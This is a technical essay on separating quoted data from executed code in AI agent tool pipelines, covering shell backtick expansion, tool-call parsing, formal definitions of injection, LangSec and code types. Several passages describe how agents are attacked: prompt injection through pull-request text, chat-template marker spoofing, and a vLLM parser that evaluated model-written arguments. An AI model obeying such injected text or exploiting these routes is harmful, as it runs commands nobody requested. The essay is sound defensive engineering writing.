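# Keeping quoted code from being executed in AI agent tool pipelines

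## Text that is carried and text that is run: how an agent's tool call works

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software, called the harness, that lets it act on other systems. The model writes text, which can include tool calls. These are requests for actions such as running a command, editing a file or opening a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a shared codebase). The harness builds the model's prompt, picks the tool calls out of the model's output and runs them.

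Agents constantly handle text that contains code, such as bug reports, documentation, logs, commit messages and web pages. Most of this code is there to be read, like a failed command quoted in a bug report. But the report passes through several programs on its way to and from the model, and some of those programs are designed to run code. If one of them runs the quoted command, the agent has done something nobody asked for. Databases and web servers have had this problem for decades. Agents have it too, and they also include a model, which follows no fixed rule for telling a quotation from an order.

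### Mention and use

Philosophers of language distinguish using an expression from mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates the difference with two sentences. "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to refer to a person, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name and is about the word itself.

The same thing happens in code. In the programming language Python, the line `len("make clean")` counts the characters between the quotation marks and returns 10. With `os.system` in place of `len`, Python passes those ten characters to a shell, the program that carries out typed commands, and the shell runs them. Mentioning code means carrying or displaying its text, and using it means having it run. The quotation marks are the same in both versions of the line. They only stop Python itself from treating the words as code, and what happens next depends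 on which function receives the string.

The logician W. V. Quine described a view on which a whole quotation "must be regarded as a single word or sign", and its parts count for no more than syllables. A Python parser treats a quoted string in much the same way. Philosophers still dispute exactly where the line falls between using words and mentioning them, and a newspaper report can use and mention a phrase at once. The distinction is usually clearer in software because a command either ran or did not.

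### Parsing, escaping and structured interfaces

Before a program can act on text, it must parse the characters into a tree of parts, such as a command, its arguments and any strings. Parsing alone is harmless. Monperrus (2026) notes in *Knowledge as Code* that a data format such as JSON, the usual format for tool calls, has a grammar but no execution of its own, and has an effect only through the code that reads it. An evaluator is any component that gives text an effect, such as a shell, a database engine, a template engine or Python's `eval` function.

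Injection occurs when text supplied as data changes what an evaluator does, beyond supplying a value. It can happen when a program builds code for the evaluator by joining strings. The programmer intends the user's text to be one leaf of a syntax tree, but the evaluator receives only characters and has to derive the tree from them. *Preventing injection attacks with syntax embeddings* (Bravenboer, Dolstra and Visser, 2010) identifies the core of the problem as the evaluator parsing the finished string into a structure other than the intended one.

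Programmers have two main remedies. The first, escaping, rewrites the string so that the evaluator should read it as a literal value. In the database language SQL, a single quote ends a string, so a program that stores the surname O'Brien doubles the quote and writes `'O''Brien'`. But as Bravenboer and colleagues observe, escaping is easy to forget, and neither the compiler nor the running program flags the omission. The second, a structured interface, takes the code in one field and the data in another, so the evaluator never parses the data as code.

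### A pull request that runs what it describes

Suppose an agent has removed a call to `make clean` from a release script. By convention, `make clean` deletes the files that a build has produced, so that the next build starts afresh. The agent now opens a pull request, and writes a description in Markdown, the light formatting language that GitHub uses, where backticks mark a word as code. Its tool call carries this argument:

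```
{"body": "Removed the call to `make clean` from the release script."}
```

The harness takes the description out of the JSON and puts it between double quotes in a command for `gh`, GitHub's command-line program (the title is left out here for brevity):

```
gh pr create --body "Removed the call to `make clean` from the release script."
```

Five readers have now handled, or are about to handle, the same sentence.

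| Reader | Meaning of the backticks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Markdown for "this is code" | A true report of a removed call |
| JSON parser | Ordinary characters in a string | The same sentence, unchanged |
| Harness | None; it copies the string | A line of shell |
| Shell | An embedded command | `make clean` runs |
| GitHub | None; the shell has consumed them | A garbled description |

The shell is following its specification. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), the standard for shells of this family, specifies that double quotes preserve the literal value of every character except the dollar sign, the backslash and the backquote (the backtick). The shell first breaks the line into words, finding where the backquoted part begins and ends without running it. It then parses the line as a call to `gh`. Before starting `gh`, it expands each word, which means running `make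 clean` and replacing the backquoted text with the command's output.

`make` normally prints the commands it runs, so the description on GitHub may read "Removed the call to rm -f app.o from the release script." The pull request opens and `gh` reports success, but the build files are gone. No attacker was involved, and one rebuild restores the files, but the shell would have run any other command between those backticks too.

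*Secure CLI Patterns for Persona Prompts*, re-cinq's guide for an agent system called Wave, includes a nearly identical case, with `make build` in place of `make clean`. The guide recommends writing the description to a file and passing the file's name to `gh`, which is sound. But it wrongly lists a shell variable inside double quotes as dangerous. The Open Group specifies that the result of an expansion inside double quotes stays literal, so the shell doesn't run backticks in the variable's value. The danger comes from pasting text into the command before the shell parses it.

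### The path of a tool call

The shell is one of several places where this can go wrong. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) traces the path of a tool call. The model generates the arguments as text. The provider's server or a local server turns that text into a tool-call object, and gateways may translate it between formats. The client library and the agent framework parse it again, a guard approves or refuses it, and an executor runs the tool and sends the output back to the model. The arguments often travel as a JSON document inside a string, which every later component has to parse again.

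Text can have an effect before the model reads it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads "skills", which are files of instructions for particular jobs. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a skill may contain an exclamation mark followed directly by a command in backticks. Claude Code runs the command, subject to its permission rules, and the model receives the output in place of the command. The marker counts only at the start of a line or after whitespace, so if an author writes it after a space just to explain it, Claude Code will still treat it as a command. Claude Code inserts the output as plain text and does not scan it again, so a marker in the output does not trigger another command.

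Next, a chat template arranges the system prompt, the user's messages and earlier tool results into one long text, with markers that show where each turn begins. A tokenizer converts this text into the numbered units that the model processes, some of which are reserved for the markers. If a web page contains the text of a marker, and the tokenizer converts it into the reserved unit, that part of the page becomes part of the conversation's structure, just as a shell can treat data as part of a command.

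Monperrus remarks that a program has two readers, a person who recovers its meaning and a machine that carries it out, whereas prose has only the person. In an agent, however, the model also reads prose and may act on it. Claude Code uses both a fixed rule and the model's judgment to handle skill names. A message that begins with `/deploy` runs the deploy skill directly, by the fixed rule. When `/deploy` appears later in the message, it gives the model permission to run the skill, and the model judges from the wording whether the user asked for it. Anthropic advises people who want to write about a skill without permitting a run to leave off the slash.

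The model's answer then goes to a tool-call parser, which is only supposed to read values. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the parser for the output of a model called Qwen3-Coder executed them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) records that the parser passed tool-call parameters to Python's `eval`, so an authenticated user who got the model to put code into an argument could run that code on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* places the fault in the conversion of complex data types. To turn the text of a list into a list, for example, the parser used a function that accepts any Python expression. The code ran during parsing, before any later guard could refuse the call. The developers have since fixed the fault.

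A guard may be a policy engine, a filter that looks for leaks, or a person who confirms each action. In the pull-request example, a guard that checks the JSON finds a request to open a pull request and properly approves it, because the shell command does not exist yet. The executor then often inserts the argument values into a command, a file path or a database query. In the example, it inserts them into a shell command, and the shell runs `make clean`. The guard and executor can also read the same bytes as different calls, a fault known as a parser differential.

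Finally, the harness adds the tool's output to the model's prompt as new text, and the process repeats. This output may be a web page, a log or somebody else's pull request, and it may contain code.

### Two faults and a reverse fault

Two things can go wrong along this path, and they need different fixes. One is injection, in which a program evaluates a string that it should have carried. This happened in the pull-request example, even though the model wrote an accurate sentence and formatted it correctly. A better model would not have helped unless it had learned to avoid backticks.

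In a prompt injection, a model follows text that it should only have reported. Suppose a second agent is summarising open pull requests, one description contains the sentence "Run `make clean` before you build," and the agent runs the command. Every parser on the path worked correctly, and `make clean` passed unchanged from the model through the guard to the shell. A structured interface would have delivered the same command. Careful parsing can't prevent this error, because the model had already treated the quoted text as an instruction before it produced a command to parse.

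The faults can also combine. In the vLLM case, the attacker needed the model to copy code into an argument and the parser to evaluate it. Removing the `eval` fixes the vulnerability whatever the model writes, while training the model to refuse leaves it exploitable by any text that gets past that training.

A security check can also make the opposite mistake and refuse or interrupt text that only mentions a command. Red Hat engineers ran into this with a skill file about commit messages. A checklist item said to mark breaking changes with an exclamation mark, which was shown in backticks. Claude Code's security check flagged this as a possible command and asked for permission. The proposed fix was to replace the backticks with double quotes. The harm is small, but the documentation had to change to suit the scanner, and people who see many such warnings have good reason to stop reading them.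 Content moderation has the same problem. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that a word-list detector cannot distinguish a slur from a sentence condemning it.

### The test for "by construction"

Many designs are said to keep data apart from code. A design does so by construction if no input string can change how the evaluator parses the fixed part, which is the part the developer wrote. In the example, the fixed part is the call to `gh` with an empty slot for the description.

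The condition fits in one line. Let c(s) be what the design hands to the evaluator when the input is the string s, and let T[s] be the intended tree, with s in it as a single leaf. The design passes if

parse(c(s)) = T[s] for every string s that it accepts.

The design may refuse some strings, since a string that never reaches the evaluator cannot alter a parse. But a design that refused every string would pass and be useless, so refusing strings that should be accepted has to count as a fault too.

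Using single quotes instead of double quotes would keep the sentence about `make clean` intact, because the shell preserves every character inside them, but it would not work for every description. The Open Group also specifies that a single quote cannot occur within single quotes, so the apostrophe in "don't" would end the string early and the shell would parse the rest of the description as part of the command.

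With an argument list, the harness gives the operating system the program's name and each argument as separate items, so no shell reads them or runs code quoted in them. This works only if the library call doesn't start a shell internally, the operating system delivers each argument unaltered, and `gh` treats the description as text. It also protects only programs started this way. In Wave, as re-cinq explains, the system's own code starts programs without a shell, but the agent's Bash tool sends its commands through one.

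When programmers have to remember to escape each string themselves, escaping only lowers the odds that inserted text will be run by accident. Bravenboer and colleagues built StringBorg, a system that generates the escaping code from a grammar of the target language and applies it to every inserted string. Programmers can't forget to escape a string within StringBorg, but the protection still depends on the grammar, the escaping rules and the generator being correct.

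The test cannot be applied to the model, because no grammar defines which parts of a prompt are instructions, so there is no intended tree to compare with the actual one. A line in the system prompt that tells the model to treat a document as data may well make it less likely to follow instructions in the document, but does not guarantee that it won't.

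## What formal language theory says about injection

Formal language theory defines a language as a set of strings and a grammar as a finite list of rules for producing them. It studies grammars and the machines that recognise the strings they generate. One rule of SQL, for instance, lets a condition consist of a value, a comparison sign and another value. Parsing a query means finding the rules that produce it, and the parse tree records those rules. The leaves of the tree are the words and symbols of the query, and each node above them is a unit such as a value, a condition or a whole statement.

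Injection changes the parse tree an evaluator builds, so formal language theory can be used to define injection exactly. The two best-known definitions differ on whether some ordinary queries count as injection.

### Two definitions of injection

*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) models a web application as a function that joins fixed strings and user inputs into a query. Under the paper's definition, each input must form a complete syntactic unit of a kind the developer permits, such as a number or a column name. This means that the parse tree must contain a node of that kind whose leaves spell out the whole input and nothing else. A query is an injection attack if it parses and at least one input fails this condition. A query that doesn't parse isn't an attack, because the database will reject it.

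In their example, an online store looks up a customer's saved cards by card type, which is a number. If the customer picks type 2, one node in the parse tree covers exactly the "2". If the input is a number followed by a further condition, the number belongs to the store's own comparison and the rest belongs to a larger expression around it. No single node covers exactly the input, so the query counts as an attack.

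Su and Wassermann built a checker, SQLCHECK, on this definition. It puts a pair of markers around each input before the application assembles its query. Before the query goes to the database, SQLCHECK parses it with an altered SQL grammar in which the markers may enclose only a permitted unit. Su and Wassermann proved that SQLCHECK passes a query if and only if the query is grammatical and is not an attack under the definition. They tested it on five web applications, each in two programming languages. In each language it blocked all 18,424 attack requests and passed all 3,824 legitimate ones, at about three milliseconds per query. The attacks came from published vulnerability reports, and nobody had designed them to defeat SQLCHECK. Su and Wassermann concede that an attacker could get past it by searching for the four-letter strings that served as markers.

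Ray and Ligatti argue in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012) that injection should be defined by whether any part of the input acts as code, not by whether the input changes the query's structure. They count everything as code except closed values, which are fully evaluated terms that contain no variables, such as a number, a quoted string or the constant TRUE. Operators, function names and column names are therefore code. An injection occurs when at least one character copied from an untrusted input ends up outside a closed value.

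One of their examples separates the two definitions. An application asks for a file name and an extension, and joins them with a dot:

```
SELECT * FROM properties WHERE filename='report.pdf'
```

The user typed `report` and `pdf`, and the application supplied everything else. The grammar treats `'report.pdf'` as a single string, so no node in the parse tree covers `report` alone. Su and Wassermann's definition therefore classifies this query as an attack. Ray and Ligatti's does not, because both inputs lie inside one closed value. Ray and Ligatti's definition is plainly right here, since the database only looks up a file.

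The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the input for the card type is `2 + 1`. This is a complete arithmetic expression, which Su and Wassermann permitted in their tests, so the query passes. Ray and Ligatti count the plus sign as code. The addition is harmless, but a function call is also a complete unit and may do a lot of harm. A developer using SQLCHECK can leave function calls off the permitted list. Ray and Ligatti reply that it is unclear how the developer would know which units to leave off, and that the right answer can depend on where the unit appears. For example, the 40 in `CHAR(40)` is code because it is part of a column's type, while the 40 in a comparison is a value.

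Ray and Ligatti's definition is closer to the distinction between mention and use, because a closed value does nothing until other code operates on it. But they deliberately left the programmer's intent out of the definition. Every query that users enter into a database administration tool therefore counts as an injection, even though the tool exists to accept SQL. Every command a model writes for an agent's shell tool is also an injection if the model counts as an untrusted source.

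The definition is also too lenient in one respect. Some languages treat a list of values as a value, and in those languages an input can end one string and begin another, turning a list of one item into a list of two. Ray and Ligatti do not count this as code injection, because the input adds only values. But if the list names the people who may read a file, the extra item can give another person access. The test for "by construction", parse(c(s)) = T[s], is stricter, and a design that allows this fails it. *Defining Code and Noncode Injection Attacks*, a later paper by Cetin, Ray and Ligatti, extends the work to attacks that inject something other than code.

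Ray and Ligatti's 2012 paper also contains a theorem directly relevant to any harness that pastes text into commands. They proved, for a simplified version of SQL, that if a program always copies some untrusted input unchanged into its query, then some input will inject code. The proof constructs that input case by case. If the copied text lands inside a string, for example, the input ends the string, adds an operator and opens a new string, which the program's own closing quote completes. The proof is specific to their simplified SQL, but they describe its techniques as general. The quotation marks a program puts around a pasted string therefore never protect it by themselves. The program has to inspect the string, rewrite it, or keep it out of the query.

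Ray and Ligatti proved that no tool can detect injections precisely just by reading a program's source code or by watching only its inputs and outputs. A precise detector has to follow each character through the running program, and they cite earlier systems in which tracking at this level slowed programs by many thousands of percent. The detector in *Diglossia* uses Ray and Ligatti's definition of code with a faster form of tracking. It maps the characters that the application itself generates to "shadow" characters that never occur in user input.

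### The condition for correct escaping

Escaping is the commonest way of rewriting a string before pasting it. An escape function is correct for a given place in a query if it passes the test for "by construction" there, that is, if

parse(prefix + escape(s) + suffix) = T[s] for every string s,

where the prefix and suffix are the developer's fixed text, and T[s] is the intended tree with s as one leaf. This requires two things. The rest of the tree has to stay the same whatever s is, and the leaf has to hold exactly s once the parser has undone the escaping. A function that deleted every quote would meet the first requirement inside a string and fail the second, turning O'Brien into OBrien. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, write the second requirement as D(E(M)) = M: decoding an encoded message must return the message. They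 trace many classic exploits to inputs for which this equation fails.

Quote-doubling passes inside an SQL string. The prefix ends with an opening quote, and the suffix begins with a closing quote followed by a character that isn't a quote. Within the string, a standard SQL parser reads two quotes in a row as one literal quote and every other character as itself. Doubling puts every quote from s in a pair, so the parser finds no unpaired quote until it reaches the suffix, and by then it has decoded exactly s. This holds for every s, including one full of semicolons, backticks and SQL keywords.

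The argument holds only if the slot is inside quotes, and a numeric slot isn't. In Su and Wassermann's example of an online store, the page doubles any quotes in the customer's name and the card type, but the query has no quotation marks around the card type. The input `2 + 1` contains no quotes, so the escape function returns it unchanged, and the parser produces a sum with three leaves where the intended tree has one. The program instead has to convert the input to a number and reject it if the conversion fails.

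The argument also holds only if the escape function and the parser divide the text into the same characters. In some encodings, one character can take up two or more bytes, with the first byte indicating that others follow. Suppose an escape function that treats each byte as a character reaches a stray first byte followed by a quote, and doubles the quote. A server using a multibyte encoding may read the stray byte and the first quote as a single character. The second quote is then unpaired and ends the string early. Sassaman and colleagues cite two PostgreSQL vulnerabilities from 2006 in which the validator and server interpreted the encoding differently in this way. PostgreSQL's developers responded by making the server reject badly encoded text.

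An escape function is therefore correct only for a particular position and a particular parser, and calling a string "escaped" means little unless both are specified. StringBorg generates escaping suited to the position, but that escaping would still fail if it didn't match how the database's parser actually behaves.

### Recognising input before acting on it

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a school of software design that treats such mismatches as the main cause of insecure software. According to its mission statement, *LangSec*, developers should define a program's valid inputs with a grammar and put a recogniser in front of the program. The recogniser rejects any input outside the grammar and turns the rest into structured data, so the code behind it never receives the raw input.

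The first principle is to recognise the whole input before acting on any of it. A "shotgun parser" instead scatters its checks through the program, which may therefore act on the start of a message before detecting that the end is malformed. The vLLM tool-call parser that used Python's `eval` departed further from the principle, because it read some arguments by executing them.

The second principle is to use the weakest language that will do the job. Theorists rank languages by the machine needed to recognise them. A regular language needs only a fixed amount of memory. A context-free language allows nesting to any depth, like brackets within brackets, and needs a stack to track what is still open. If the language is also deterministic, the machine reads from left to right with at most one possible move at each step. Formats in which one part determines the structure of another, such as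 a field that gives the length of the next field, generally need a more powerful machine. Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation, rank highest.

A recogniser has to be at least as powerful as its language. A simple pattern filter with a fixed amount of memory can't check brackets nested to arbitrary depth. Several research tools had approximated the set of permitted SQL queries with a regular language, but Sassaman and colleagues found that PostgreSQL's grammar nests without limit in several places, one of which puts a complete statement inside another statement's parentheses. They doubt that such tools would withstand an attacker who targeted the difference between the approximation and the actual grammar. The slogan "The power that is not there cannot be hijacked," from *LANGSEC explained in a few slogans*, means that a language more powerful than the job needs gives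 the extra power to whoever writes the input.

LangSec's third principle is that the sender and the receiver of a message need equivalent parsers. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) describes a violation of this principle in Apple's iOS, which had at least four XML parsers. They identified different start and end points for a slightly malformed comment. An app could obtain permissions that Apple had not granted by listing them in text that one parser skipped as a comment and another read as real. A guard and an executor that parse a tool call separately are exposed to the same fault.

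### When two parsers can be shown to agree

Whether an algorithm can check that two parsers accept the same inputs depends on the class of language. For context-free grammars, a computer can find a disagreement, if one exists, by testing every string against both grammars in order of length. If the grammars agree, this search never ends, so a complete method also needs a second procedure that stops when they agree.

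There is a procedure for deciding whether two deterministic parsers for context-free languages accept the same strings. A deterministic parser has at most one possible move at each point, so two of them can read the same string side by side. But their stacks can grow without limit, which leaves infinitely many situations to compare. The problem stayed open for decades, until Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that two equivalent deterministic parsers always have a finite proof of their equivalence. A computer can alternate between searching for that proof and searching for a string that only one parser accepts, and one of the searches must succeed.

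No general method can decide whether two context-free grammars are equivalent, because the machines that recognise context-free languages may guess. A finished run of a computer program can be written out, step by step, as one string. A string is not a genuine record of such a run if it is badly formed or if at least one step does not follow from the step before. With suitable notation, a guessing machine with a stack can pick the place where the mistake is and check only that place, so the strings that are *not* genuine records form a context-free language. This language contains every string exactly when the program never halts, because only then are there no genuine records. A method for deciding equivalence could therefore compare this language's grammar with a grammar for all strings to decide whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

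The LangSec literature is sometimes careless about the boundary between deterministic and other context-free grammars. Sassaman and colleagues state that every unambiguous context-free grammar, meaning one that gives each string a single parse tree, is deterministic. Even-length palindromes are a counterexample, because each has one parse tree but a machine reading from left to right can't detect the middle. The slogan sheet recommends "only regular and context-free protocols" to ensure equivalent parsers, but this is also too broad because the guarantee covers only the deterministic ones.

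Even for deterministic languages, equivalence isn't enough for a security engineer, because two grammars can accept the same strings and build different trees. One might read `5 - 2 - 1` as (5 − 2) − 1, which is 2, and the other as 5 − (2 − 1), which is 4. A security engineer also needs to know whether everything a guard lets through lies within some safe set. Sassaman and colleagues note that this problem, called containment, is undecidable even for two deterministic context-free languages. It becomes decidable if the safe set is regular, which is a practical reason to define safe sets with very simple rules.

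According to Sassaman and colleagues, PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL all parse SQL queries with deterministic context-free grammars, so a checker's grammar could in principle be proved equivalent to the database's. Dejector, a checker from 2005, needs no such proof because it reuses PostgreSQL's own grammar. The developer supplies a set of known-good queries, Dejector discards every grammar rule that those queries do not use, and a parser generator turns the remaining rules into a recogniser. However, the checker works with only one revision of the PostgreSQL parser.

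Shell text is much harder to check. An alias can replace a command word before the shell's grammar applies, so the same line may parse differently depending on earlier commands. The shell language is also Turing-complete, so although a guard may well be able to tell whether a script is grammatical, no guard can decide for every script whether it will ever delete a file. A guard can instead recognise a small part of the language completely, such as one named program followed by literal arguments, and refuse everything else. It will then refuse many harmless commands too.

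### Flaws in processing and flaws in forwarding

None of these principles directly addresses the pull request that ran `make clean`. The JSON parser and the shell both recognised their whole input, and neither had a bug. Poll, in *LangSec revisited* (2018), explains such cases by distinguishing two kinds of input flaw. A processing flaw is a fault in the code that reads an input, such as a PDF viewer that writes past the end of its memory when it opens a malformed file. A forwarding flaw, which the pull request exploited, arises when a program passes input to another component, which then correctly does something the program's developers never meant to request. A processing flaw lets an attacker exploit behaviour that a programmer introduced by accident, whereas a forwarding flaw involves behaviour that the programmers of the shell or database built on purpose and somebody else exposed by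 accident.

Poll observed that nearly all the work presented at the annual LangSec workshop dealt with processing flaws and aimed to remove parser bugs and parser differentials. Removing every parser bug would still leave forwarding flaws. Poll also doubts that the advice against scattered parsing can fully apply to forwarding flaws, because a database must do some parsing of its own to process what it receives.

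Poll first blames concatenation, the joining of strings, and describes it as a form of unparsing. Unparsing turns a tree back into text, but a program that builds a query by joining strings never had a tree. Poll also blames the use of strings in general. A string can hold an email address, a file name, a fragment of a web page or a shell command, and its type doesn't show which it holds or whether anyone has checked it. A function that accepts a string often accepts anything a whole language can express, including capabilities the caller never needed.

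Poll (2024) argues in the lecture notes *Secure Input Handling* that input cannot do damage while a program carries it around as an uninterpreted block, and that the danger starts when some component parses it. The notes divide input-handling flaws into buggy parsing and unintended parsing. Taken literally, "strings considered harmful" is too broad, because some input, such as a pull-request description, has to remain text. The problem with an ordinary string type is that it gives no warning of where unintended parsing will happen.

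The distinction also affects where a fix belongs. Poll argues that a program that chooses a powerful interface, such as one that accepts arbitrary SQL, must ensure that input cannot subvert its queries. Rewriting input as it arrives works poorly because the program often does not yet know whether the text will go into a query, a file path or a web page. PHP's `magic_quotes` setting, which escaped all incoming data the same way, failed for this reason. Poll prefers to limit what the interface can express. Parameterised queries do this by accepting input only as values.

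### What a verified parser adds

The strongest available evidence that a parser is free of processing flaws is a computer-checked proof. Sassaman and colleagues list three properties that such a proof can establish: soundness (the parser accepts only strings in its language), completeness (it accepts every string in that language), and termination (it eventually stops on every input). Tests check only some inputs, so they can't establish any of these properties for all inputs.

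Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change this, because an invented step in a proof does no damage. A small, verified proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a project with the verification company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it many generated inputs.

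The proofs cover every input below a size limit, rather than a sample. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 test entry points and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Each proof establishes that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This rules out a large class of processing flaws, but it does not establish that a library reads its format correctly, because a parser can exit normally after building the wrong tree.

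A proof of soundness and completeness would show that a parser accepts exactly the inputs its grammar allows. Somebody still has to choose the grammar, and the code that uses the parser's output has to handle everything the grammar allows. Ali and colleagues describe a correctly formatted picture that made Android phones restart endlessly when set as wallpaper. Converting its colours produced an out-of-range number, and a perfect image parser would still have accepted the picture. A proof about one parser also doesn't cover other components that read the same bytes, unless they use the same parser or have a matching proof.

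Such proofs do not cover forwarding flaws. A proof about the shell's parser would show that the shell treats the text between the backticks as a command, as its standard requires. To rule out the accidental `make clean`, a proof would have to cover the harness that builds the line and show that the shell parses any description as a single leaf of its parse tree.

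## Type systems that treat code as a separate kind of value

A type checker can supply part of this missing proof each time a program compiles. It rejects a program that passes a string to a function that takes a number. If the language has a type for program fragments that is separate from strings, the checker can also reject a program that passes a string to an evaluator that takes code. Language designers built such code types mainly for writing programs that generate other, faster programs, but the types also limit what an untrusted string can do.

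### Code as trees in Lisp

Lisp, which John McCarthy described in 1960, has no separate type for code, but it avoids much of the trouble with strings because its programs are nested lists that other Lisp programs can build and take apart. Lisp normally evaluates a list as a call, so `(+ 1 2)` yields 3. The `quote` operator prevents this. `(quote (+ 1 2))`, usually shortened to `'(+ 1 2)`, yields a list of three items that the program can store or inspect. The `eval` function runs such a list as code.

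Quasiquote builds a list from a template. In the function below, the backtick opens the template and the comma marks a slot.

```
(define (make-copy name)
  `(copy-file ,name "backup.txt"))
```

If `name` holds the string ``notes on `make clean`.txt``, the function returns a three-item list whose second item is that string. When `eval` runs the list, it does not parse the string's characters, because the string is already a leaf of the tree. The template passes the "by construction" test for every string.

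The template fails for some other values. If the program reads the name from a settings file using Lisp's own reader, which turns text into whatever Lisp value the text describes, `name` may hold a list such as `(run-make "clean")`. The template puts this list in the slot, and `eval` treats it as a call and runs it before copying anything. Writing `',name` in the template would make the inserted value safe by putting a quote in front of it, but this is a form of escaping. A programmer can forget the quote, and nothing flags the omission because Lisp has no type that separates a list to keep from a list to run.

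### The type "box A"

Rowan Davies and Frank Pfenning described a separate type for code in *A Modal Analysis of Staged Computation* (2001). They took it from modal logic, the logic of necessity, in which □A (read "box A") means that A is necessarily true. In their system, □A is the type of code that yields a value of type A when it runs. The number 5 has type Int, the text "2 + 3" has type String, and the code `box (2 + 3)` has type □Int.

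The system has two constructs for code. `box e` turns the expression e into code without running it. `let box u = e₁ in e₂` evaluates e₁, which must produce a piece of code, and lets e₂ refer to that code as u.

The type checker keeps two lists of variables, which logicians call contexts. The ordinary context, Γ, holds variables such as function arguments, which get their values while the program runs. The code context, Δ, holds variables that stand for pieces of code, and only `let box` adds to it. The notation Δ ; Γ ⊢ e : A means that e has type A, given the variables in both contexts. A dot stands for an empty context. The two rules are:

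```
box:      if    Δ ; · ⊢ e : A
          then  Δ ; Γ ⊢ box e : □A

let box:  if    Δ ; Γ ⊢ e₁ : □A   and   Δ, u:A ; Γ ⊢ e₂ : B
          then  Δ ; Γ ⊢ (let box u = e₁ in e₂) : B
```

The rule for `box` empties the ordinary context before it checks e, so boxed code can refer to code variables but not to the arguments of the enclosing function.

When a program reaches `let box u = box e₁ in e₂`, it replaces every u in e₂ with e₁ and continues. If u is inside another `box`, e₁ becomes part of a larger piece of code, but if u is outside any `box`, the program runs e₁.

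This gives a function from □A to A, which is a typed version of `eval`:

1. If x has type □A, then · ; x:□A ⊢ x : □A.
2. A code variable u of type A can serve as an expression of type A, so u:A ; x:□A ⊢ u : A.
3. By the `let box` rule, · ; x:□A ⊢ (let box u = x in u) : A.
4. Making x an argument gives the function λx. let box u = x in u, which has type □A → A.

The code is safe to run because it is closed, meaning it doesn't depend on any variable that might lack a value. The `box` rule keeps ordinary variables out, and the program replaces each code variable with actual code before running anything.

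No function goes in the other direction, from A to □A, for every type A. The checker rejects the obvious candidate, λx. box x, because the `box` rule has to check x with an empty ordinary context, and x is an ordinary variable. More generally, types in this system correspond to formulas of the modal logic S4, and programs correspond to proofs, so a program of type A → □A for arbitrary A would be a proof that whatever is true is necessarily true. That isn't a theorem of S4, because A can be true in the present situation and false in another possible one. In practice, a value of type A may also be a compiled function, and the program can't in general recover source code from it.

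For some particular types the conversion does exist. A program can turn a truth value into code by choosing between `box true` and `box false`. It can convert a string one character at a time:

```
lift ""      = box ""
lift (c :: s) = let box h = liftChar c in
                let box t = lift s in
                box (h :: t)
```

Here `::` puts a character at the front of a string, and `liftChar` picks the matching entry from a fixed table of boxed characters. The resulting code only rebuilds the original string. Practical languages usually have a built-in `lift` that produces a string literal directly.

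### What the types rule out

When a program in this system generates code, it can only lift an untrusted string into a literal or examine the string to choose among pieces of code that the programmer boxed in advance. Either way, every operator and function call in the generated code comes from a `box` in the program's own source, and the string's characters never become program text.

In the core of Davies and Pfenning's system, where every program finishes, no function can turn every string into code of whatever type the caller asks for. Combined with `eval`, such a function would produce a value of every type from a single string, including types that have no values. A parser must therefore be able to fail, so its type is String → option □A, where an option holds either a value or nothing.

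A language can include such a parser, and many applications need one. The parser allows text to become code again, but only where a program calls it. A reviewer can check where the argument to each call came from, instead of checking every line that joins two strings. Some large software companies get a similar benefit more simply, by wrapping strings in a type whose values only approved functions can create.

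With code types, the file-copying example looks like this. `Unit` is the type of an empty value, so `Unit → Unit` describes a program that takes no input and returns no result. `copy` is a library function that generated code may call.

```
makeCopy : String → □(Unit → Unit)
makeCopy name =
  let box src = lift name in
  box (fun () → copy src "backup.txt")
```

The checker starts with `name` in the ordinary context. `lift name` has type □String, so `let box` puts `src` in the code context, and code inside the box can use `src`. If the programmer forgets to lift the name, an omission that Lisp let through, and writes `copy name "backup.txt"` inside the box, the compiler rejects the program with a type error because `name` is an ordinary variable.

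For the file name ``notes on `make clean`.txt``, `makeCopy` returns

```
box (fun () → copy "notes on `make clean`.txt" "backup.txt")
```

Running this code copies one file and does not run `make clean`.

The guarantee depends on the type checker, `lift`, and the substitution step that builds the code all being correct, and on `copy` treating its argument only as a file name. It can also fail if the language or a library offers a function that runs a plain string as code, as Python's `os.system` does. The signature of such a function contains no code type, so the checker will accept a call that brings back the flaw in the pull-request example.

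### Open code and variable scope

Closed code is safe to run but awkward to build. Suppose a program generates code to compute xⁿ for a known n. With `box`, each piece has to be a complete function, so the code for x² is a function that calls a second function that calls a third. A programmer would rather generate `x * x` directly, but the program must then handle the fragment `x`, which is called open code because the function that gives x a value is not yet complete.

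Taha and Sheard's *Multi-Stage Programming with Explicit Annotations* presents MetaML, a language that treats code as a separate kind of value, as an alternative to the "programs-as-strings" view of code generation. Angle brackets delay an expression, so `<40+2>` is code. A tilde, called escape (unrelated to escaping a string), inserts one fragment into another. If `a` is `<1+4>`, then `<72+~a>` gives `<72+(1+4)>`. `run` executes code, and `lift` computes a value and then turns it into code, so `lift (2+3)` gives `<5>`.

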